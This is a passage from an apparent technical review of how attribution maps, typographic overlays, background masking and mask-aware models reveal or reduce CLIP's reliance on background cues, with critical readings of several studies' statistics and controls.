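About 95 percent of the pictures had only one region within that limit, so there was rarely another region to choose. Allowing a loss of 0.20 instead made a repair possible for about 2 percent of the COCO failures and 7 percent of the VOC failures. Replacements also tended to lie less on the object. Among the 48 failures repaired on COCO under the strict limit, the share of the region inside the target's boxes fell by 14 to 20 points on average. Forming the regions differently would probably help more, for example by grouping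 patches according to how they change the gap between the target and its closest rival.

### What people can and can't judge

Agarwal and colleagues asked 41 participants to compare maps from CCI, Grad-ECLIP, MaskCLIP and Grad-CAM and pick the one that best highlighted the features relevant for distinguishing the target class. Participants preferred CCI's map in 91.2 percent of comparisons.

This shows that CCI's maps match people's ideas of what distinguishes a class, but people can't tell from a picture which features CLIP used. If CLIP recognized a water ouzel by the water, most people would probably still choose the map that highlights the bird. CCI's maps also consist of solid regions, which may look more convincing than scattered spots.

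Zhao and colleagues gave 34 people a task with a right answer: guessing which of two captions CLIP would score higher for a picture. Each person judged five pictures without maps, then five more with Grad-ECLIP maps for both captions. Accuracy rose from 67.6 to 80.0 percent.

This is better evidence than a preference, because a map can only help if it reveals something about CLIP's score. But the gain is about 0.6 of a question per person, and the p-value of 0.032 comes from a one-sided test (a two-sided test would give about 0.066). The maps always came in the second half, so practice may have helped too. Maps that only outlined what the captions mentioned might also have helped, by making mismatched captions easier to notice. Using such maps as a control would show whether Grad-ECLIP's maps reveal anything more about CLIP.

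### Two maps of the same errors

Attribution methods can give quite different results for the same images. On the Waterbirds images that CLIP misclassified, CCI assigned about four times as much heat to the background as the decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues did (0.1639 versus 0.0423).

The disagreement alone doesn't show which method is right, because CCI's large clusters can inflate the background's share and the decomposition can credit the bird with information about the water. Agarwal and colleagues also don't report the same figures for correctly classified pictures. If CCI's figure were 0.16 for those too, it wouldn't help identify errors caused by the background.

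Waterbirds makes it fairly easy to test whether an attribution map shows when the background caused an error, because its images are cut-out birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. One could paste each misclassified bird onto several backgrounds of the other kind and check whether CLIP then classifies it correctly. The better map for this purpose puts more heat on the background in images whose errors disappear and less in those whose errors remain.

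### Planting a cue

Researchers can also get a right answer by training a model to rely on a cue they chose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) with classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds, none of which was a CLIP-style model. The hand X-ray model sorted images by age group, and they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. In other versions the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

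They then checked that the model had learned the cue by adding it to pictures the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as reliant if more than 85 percent of these pictures switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent switched for every cue and class.

The table shows how similar the maps for the hand X-rays were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. All four methods use gradients.

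| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model's map of a tagged picture, and the tag alone (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Reliant and normal models' maps of an untagged picture (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged picture, and the tag alone (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

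The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but also fairly strongly when it didn't. Someone who saw only the maps from the second case would wrongly conclude that the model relied on the tag. Guided Backprop was best at finding the tag and worst in both other comparisons. It also fails the randomization check, as some other methods do, so its maps probably depend more on what stands out in the picture than on the model. None of the methods reliably detected reliance on the blur.

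Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a cue that the user doesn't already suspect. In the second row, the two models' maps were only weakly similar for three of the methods, so the maps did contain some trace of the difference. But a user normally has just one model, and no map of an untagged picture can point to the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view, that some explanations can help to detect unknown cues. Both views can be correct if the maps contain information about the cue that people can't easily see.

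A study with 200 participants suggests that people have trouble using attribution maps. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the model relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation, whether or not participants knew that such cues were possible. Only participants who knew about such cues and used TCAV, a method that tests for concepts the user names, clearly rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

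For CLIP, this suggests forming a hypothesis before looking at any maps. To test whether CLIP relies on water to recognize ducks, a researcher would make attribution maps for pictures that contain water, using the text "a photo of a duck". The set would also include pictures in which changing the water has no effect on the score, to see how often the maps highlight the water anyway.

### Pasting text onto photographs

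A weakness in CLIP allows a similar test without any training. If someone pastes the name of another object onto a photograph, CLIP often labels the photograph with that name. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which such text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percent on average.

*Dyslexify* (2025) takes photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and writes a wrong class name at a random place on each. Simple classifiers trained on the final class token of OpenCLIP models identified the added name more than 99 percent of the time. This shows that the word's identity reaches the class token, but not that it changes CLIP's answer in every picture.

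One way to test an attribution method is to paste a misleading word onto photographs and keep those in which the word changes the model's answer. Suppose a photograph of a boar has scaled scores of 30 for "boar" and 18 for "cauliflower", and pasting the word "cauliflower" onto it changes them to 27 and 29. The word raised the "cauliflower" score by 11 and caused the error, so a faithful map for "cauliflower" should highlight it. The original photograph shows what was behind the word, so the comparison does not require choosing a fill colour.

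*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses pictures of this kind, including a boar with "cauliflower" on a neon sign, to find the attention heads that respond to text. When the overlays contained no text, the signal that identifies these heads largely disappeared in ViT-H/14, but how specific the signal was to text varied between models. A blank sign would be a useful control for attribution maps too. If a map highlights the blank sign as strongly as one with text, the attribution method may be highlighting any conspicuous object.

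Pasted text is small and sharp-edged, however, while scenery covers much of the picture. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that a method could find every sign and still miss a cue like the blurred background. The CLIP models that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on objects with characteristic background colours would be a harder test. One could change the colour behind an object, keep the pictures whose predictions change, and check whether the maps highlight the background.

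## Removing the background to improve classification

If CLIP labels a landbird "waterbird" because of the water behind it, hiding the water should correct the label. A gain in accuracy after removing the background is evidence that the background was causing errors, provided the change did not help in some other way. A loss is harder to interpret because the mask may have covered part of the object, the background may have contained useful evidence, or the blank area may itself have caused errors.

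### Masking and pruning on eight datasets

Zawish and Davy tested background removal on eight datasets with an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 that cuts each picture into 256 patches. Their method, MARS, encodes the whole picture once and sorts the patches into three clusters by their final vectors. It picks one cluster as the object, blacks out everything else, and encodes the picture again with only half the tokens. MARS is slower than ordinary CLIP because it encodes every picture twice, although dropping tokens, known as pruning, usually saves computation.

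The comparison also includes FastV, which drops half of the tokens partway through the network based on how much attention they receive. It does not locate the object. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Complete picture | MARS | FastV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 67.3% | 59.3% |
| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 40.3% | 26.2% |
| MetaShifts | 86.7% | 52.2% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 64.7% | 75.6% |
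| ImageNet-9 | 87.5% | 26.3% | 85.3% |
| OxfordPets | 52.6% | 0.0% | 52.6% |
| Caltech101 | 22.2% | 0.0% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet-D | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first four datasets, each group combines a class with an incidental attribute. In ImageNet-9, one group has the original backgrounds and the other has random ones. In the last three, each class is a group, so the zero for OxfordPets means that CLIP misclassified every picture of at least one breed.

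The Waterbirds result is fairly good evidence that the background was misleading CLIP. Average accuracy also rose, from 77.8 to 80.3 percent, so masking didn't just move errors from one group to another. The black fill doesn't explain the gain, because dropping the tokens outside the object without any fill gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.3 percent. But FastV achieved about half of the gain without locating the bird. It may happen to drop mostly background, or having fewer tokens may help for some other reason. Dropping a random half of the tokens would help to distinguish these explanations.

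The UrbanCars result is weaker evidence. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, so guessing would be right about half the time. CLIP's average accuracy was 51.2 percent on the complete pictures and 54.6 percent with MARS, only slightly better than guessing in either case. The gain may therefore come from a weaker general preference for one answer rather than less reliance on the scenery.

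The largest losses probably come from hiding the object. On ImageNet-9, worst-group accuracy fell by 61 points, although one of the two groups has random backgrounds that offer no useful context. *Noise or Signal* found much smaller background gaps, of 6 to 22 points. The black fill explains some, but not most, of the loss. Masking with a grayscale fill still reduced worst-group accuracy on ImageNet-9 by 50 percent in relative terms, compared with 63 percent for black.

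### The Spurious Inversion Metric

Zawish and Davy propose a way to predict whether masking will help before running it. They compare how well the background patches and the object patches match a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird". If $\bar s_{bg}(g)$ and $\bar s_{fg}(g)$ are the average cosines for background and object patches in group $g$, and there are $G$ groups, the Spurious Inversion Metric (SIM) is

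$$SIM = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\bar s_{bg}(g)-\bar s_{fg}(g)\right)$$

A positive value means that the background matches the prompt better than the object does, so masking the background should help. They suggest this happens because birds and cars vary a lot in appearance while their usual surroundings vary less, so training aligns the surroundings more consistently with the name.

SIM was positive for Waterbirds, UrbanCars and MetaShifts and negative for the other five datasets. Its sign correctly predicted whether masking would help or harm accuracy for every dataset except MetaShifts. Random guessing would get at least seven of the eight right with a probability of 0.035. However, this result counts ImageNet-D as a correct prediction of harm, although accuracy there was zero with and without masking. Zawish and Davy point out that without this tie, SIM was right for six of seven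 datasets and the probability is 0.063. If the tie counts as harm, always predicting harm would have been right for six of the eight datasets, one fewer than SIM.

A bigger problem is how MARS picks the object. It picks the worst-matching cluster on datasets where Zawish and Davy expect a spurious background, and the best-matching one on datasets such as CelebA. SIM compares the same two regions, so this rule largely determines the sign of SIM.

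Suppose a picture has three clusters of equal size, whose patches have average cosines of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.26 with the prompt. For the same picture and model, SIM depends on which cluster is treated as the object. If it is the worst match, the background averages 0.24 and SIM is +0.04, but if it is the best match, the background averages 0.21 and SIM is −0.05.

The published signs fit this explanation. For all six CLIP models that Zawish and Davy tested, SIM was positive on the same three datasets and negative on the same five. Those three are also the datasets where they expected masking to help. They don't state which rule they used for ImageNet-9, OxfordPets, Caltech101 and ImageNet-D, but it was probably the reversed one, because the first rule was unlikely to produce negative values. In that case, the seven correct signs mainly show that their expectations were right for seven datasets.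 Someone with a new dataset would need to know where the spurious cue is before calculating SIM, even though SIM is supposed to reveal it.

The reversed rule could also explain why accuracy collapsed on OxfordPets. Li and colleagues found an "opposite visualization", in which backgrounds match better than objects. If this also holds for photographs of pets, keeping the best-matching cluster would keep the sofa and black out the cat. The drop in accuracy would then not show whether the sofa was useful.

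Zawish and Davy's appendices compare masks from two versions of their own clustering program, but don't compare either version's masks with true outlines. The two versions' masks had an average IoU with each other of 0.68 on Waterbirds and 0.60 on UrbanCars. Waterbirds would be convenient for testing the masks against true outlines because its birds are cut-outs.

### Results across six CLIP models

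Zawish and Davy also use SIM to choose between methods, applying MARS when it is positive and FastV when it is negative. Across the eight datasets and six models, this rule picked the method with the higher worst-group accuracy in 31 of 48 cases. Always picking FastV would have been right in 27.

The result of 31 out of 48 isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven out of eight. It comes from comparing MARS with FastV instead of with the full image, and it counts eight ties as failures, whereas the earlier result counts its only tie as a success. Without the ties, SIM was right in 31 of 40 cases. The 48 cases also aren't independent, since SIM failed on MetaShifts with all six models.

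The size of SIM wasn't a reliable guide either. Its highest value was 0.085, for ViT-H/14 on Waterbirds, but MARS reached a worst-group accuracy of only 12 percent there, compared with 45 percent for FastV. In the main experiment, choosing the method by SIM gave an average worst-group accuracy of 49.4 percent across the datasets, while always using FastV gave 51.1 percent. The difference comes entirely from MetaShifts, where CLIP already had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7 percent, so masking had little harm to undo.

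### Keeping the patches that match the text

The study also tests text-guided pruning in an experiment that doesn't depend on the rule for finding the object. This method keeps the half of the patches that best match the text. If those patches showed the object, the method should work about as well as FastV, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on seven of the eight datasets, including a drop from 50.8 to 18.5 percent on Waterbirds.

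This supports the claim that a patch's match with the text is a poor guide to where the bird is. It is weaker evidence that the reversal happens only when the spurious cue is in the background. On CelebA, where SIM suggests that the face matches the prompt better than its surroundings do, text-guided pruning still lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.6 to 74.0 percent, slightly more than FastV did. The results fit a more general reversal like the one Li and colleagues found. A useful control would be to keep the half of the patches that match *worst*, because pruning should then help on Waterbirds.

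### Models that take a mask as input

Blacking out the background destroys whatever useful information it contains. *Alpha-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the whole picture and adds the mask as a fourth input channel next to red, green and blue. The weights for this channel start at zero, so the mask initially has no effect. *Alpha-CLIP* then trains the image encoder on millions of regions with matching descriptions. In a tenth of the training examples, the mask covers the whole picture so that the model can still describe complete scenes.

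On ImageNet-S, accuracy with the larger ViT-L/14 model depended on how precisely the mask marked the object.

| Model and mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 73.5% |
| Alpha-CLIP, whole picture marked | 73.4% |
| Alpha-CLIP, rectangle around the object | 75.6% |
| Alpha-CLIP, exact outline | 77.4% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on blanked backgrounds | 63.5% |

Alpha-CLIP does no better than ordinary CLIP when the mask covers the whole image, so the improvement comes from the outline rather than the extra training alone. ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, and the outline shows which one the label refers to. If a picture shows a dog next to a bucket and the label is "dog", outlining the dog gives away part of the answer. CLIP therefore may not have misused the scenery in every picture that the outline helps it classify correctly. To separate the effect of removing scenery from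 that of identifying the labeled object, one could mark every prominent object and leave out only the scenery.

The last row comes from the mask-adapted model of Liang and colleagues, which received the same exact outlines with everything else blanked out. Poor masks therefore can't explain its loss of 10 points. The missing context could explain it, but so could the model's fine-tuning for segmentation, which may have made it worse at naming ImageNet classes.

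Dinh-Duc, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *LAS-CLIP*, leave all of CLIP's weights unchanged. A small added network reads the mask and produces a number $B$ for every pair of tokens and every attention head in the last three layers. CLIP adds these numbers to its usual attention inputs:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}+B\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. Setting $B$ to minus infinity for every background patch would block attention to the background. LAS-CLIP learns milder adjustments that depend on the head and each token's content. The added network has fewer than 150,000 parameters. With exact outlines, LAS-CLIP does slightly better than Alpha-CLIP on ImageNet-S (77.6 percent with ViT-L/14).

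Alpha-CLIP and LAS-CLIP respond differently to a wrong mask. For one picture, Dinh-Duc and colleagues used the text "Man in USA T-shirt" with a mask over a pizza. Alpha-CLIP's heatmap moved to the pizza, while LAS-CLIP's stayed mostly on the man. The researchers conclude that Alpha-CLIP has become too dependent on the mask. The paper's examples are selected, however, and following the mask isn't always a fault. If the question is whether the marked region shows a man, a model should focus on the pizza and give a low score.

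They also measured accuracy on ImageNet-S after distorting the correct masks. When the distorted masks had an IoU of only about 0.30 with the originals, LAS-CLIP's advantage reached 2.0 points for enlarged masks and 1.7 for shifted ones. Shrinking the masks hurt both models about equally. LAS-CLIP is therefore somewhat more tolerant of inaccurate masks, but they didn't test masks placed on an entirely different object.

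Both LAS-CLIP and Alpha-CLIP still receive the background, but LAS-CLIP has an advantage for studying CLIP because switching off its mask gives exactly the original model. Any change in its score comes from the mask and the added network, whereas a change in Alpha-CLIP's score can also come from its different weights.

### Scoring the object and the whole picture separately

Another option is to classify the object with and without its surroundings and then choose between the answers. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, do this with a method called RCOR. A detector draws rectangles around likely objects and gives each an objectness score $w_k$, which is high for things that look like complete objects. The classifier labels each crop with confidence $p_k$, and RCOR keeps the crop with the highest product $w_k p_k$. It uses that crop's label if

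$$w_k\,p_k > w_1\,p_F$$

where $w_1$ is the highest objectness score in the picture and $p_F$ is the classifier's confidence for the complete picture. Otherwise, it uses the label for the complete picture.

In one example, CLIP mislabels the full image "tennis ball" with 89 percent confidence but correctly labels the crop "apple" with 99 percent. In another, it mislabels a cropped car "plug" with 46 percent confidence but correctly labels the full image "car" with 80 percent. RCOR gives the correct label in both cases.

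The table shows some results for SigLIP 2. Hard ImageNet contains 15 ImageNet classes that usually appear in characteristic surroundings, and ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong.

| Pictures | Complete picture | Object crop | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| CounterAnimal, easy | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
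| CounterAnimal, hard | 82.4% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |

Cropping out the surroundings narrowed the gap between easy and hard CounterAnimal photographs by only 1.6 points, from 9.5 to 7.9. This agrees with the OCCAM results for CLIP models trained on newer data. RCOR did better than classifying the full image on both the easy and hard photographs, but it combines two predictions, which often helps even when neither is related to the background. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of the gain.

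Cropping also enlarges the object, and another of their results suggests that this matters a great deal. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet labels, object crops raised accuracy on the hard CounterAnimal photographs from 71.6 to 77.6 percent. Cropping to the centre of the photograph, without locating the animal, raised it to 76.7 percent, which is about five of the six points gained. On ImageNet-A, by contrast, object crops gained almost 20 points and centre crops only 3, so locating the object made much more difference there.

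### Bad crops or useful context

Removing the background lowers accuracy most clearly on Hard ImageNet. Janouskova and colleagues attribute the loss to the detector, which sometimes crops the wrong object. They tested this explanation on ConvNeXt by giving the detector the correct class name. If bad crops caused the loss, better crops should restore the accuracy.

| Model | Complete picture | Automatic crop | Crop found with the correct name |
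|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 81.3% | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| ConvNeXt fine-tuned on crops | – | 72.3% | 80.9% |

The explanation holds for the fine-tuned model. Better crops raised its accuracy by almost 9 points, nearly to the level the original model reached with complete pictures, so the objects alone must contain enough information to recognize most of them. For the original model, better crops tripled the loss of accuracy. The automatic crops had probably helped it by including some of the surroundings. EVA-02, a much larger classifier, followed the same pattern, with an accuracy of 90.0 percent on complete pictures, 86.1 percent on automatic crops and 79.5 percent on the better crops.

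The original model's drop is therefore mostly evidence that it used the context, although unfamiliar close-ups may also have contributed. The context was leading to correct answers, so the drop isn't evidence of misuse. Janouskova and colleagues did not repeat the test with SigLIP 2, so its 17-point drop on Hard ImageNet could come from either the lost context or the unfamiliar close-ups.

The same test would be useful for masks, with exact outlines replacing the automatic ones. If accuracy recovers, the automatic masks caused the loss. If it doesn't, the next step is to put each object on another background typical of its class. If accuracy then recovers, the model was missing its usual context, but if it stays low, cutting out the object probably caused the loss.

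### Training a classifier with CLIP's maps

CLIP's attribution maps can also help to train a different model to ignore the background. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical training set in which every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. The labels would be exactly the same if the task were to classify the backgrounds, so the model can't determine which of the two it should learn without the additional information that the classes are kinds of bird.

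Their method, SupER, supplies this information by making a CLIP attribution map for the prompt "a bird". It trains a new network whose features are split into a relevant part and an irrelevant part, each with its own classifier and its own attribution map. If $M$ is CLIP's map, with values from 0 to 1, and $M_{rel}$ and $M_{irr}$ are the maps of the two parts, training reduces

$$\|M_{rel}-M\|^2 + \|M_{irr}-(1-M)\|^2$$

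along with the usual classification errors. The relevant part learns to use the regions that CLIP highlights, and the irrelevant part learns to use everything else. At test time, SupER uses only the relevant part.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on the usual Waterbirds and on a version where every training bird is on the expected background.

| Method | 95% on the expected background | 100% on the expected background |
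|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 70.2% | 48.8% |
| Ordinary classifier | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary classifier, backgrounds removed | 85.6% | 83.0% |

SupER's accuracy is close to that of a classifier trained and tested on images without backgrounds, and far above CLIP's, even though CLIP supplies the maps. This is possible because "bird" applies to both classes, so a map for "bird" only has to show where the bird is. CLIP tends to use the water when it has to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

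Replacing "bird" with "animal" in the prompt lowered worst-group accuracy by 29 points on the first version of Waterbirds and 45 on the second, while replacing it with "songbird" lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on either. The maps for "animal" probably covered the birds less well, but Liu and colleagues don't measure this.

SupER's success shows that the maps for "bird" fall on the bird often enough to be useful. It doesn't show that the maps are faithful, because a segmentation program that outlined every bird without running CLIP would probably guide the training just as well. The approach also needs a prompt that separates the core from the incidental. The prompt for CelebA, "human", doesn't separate hair from gender.
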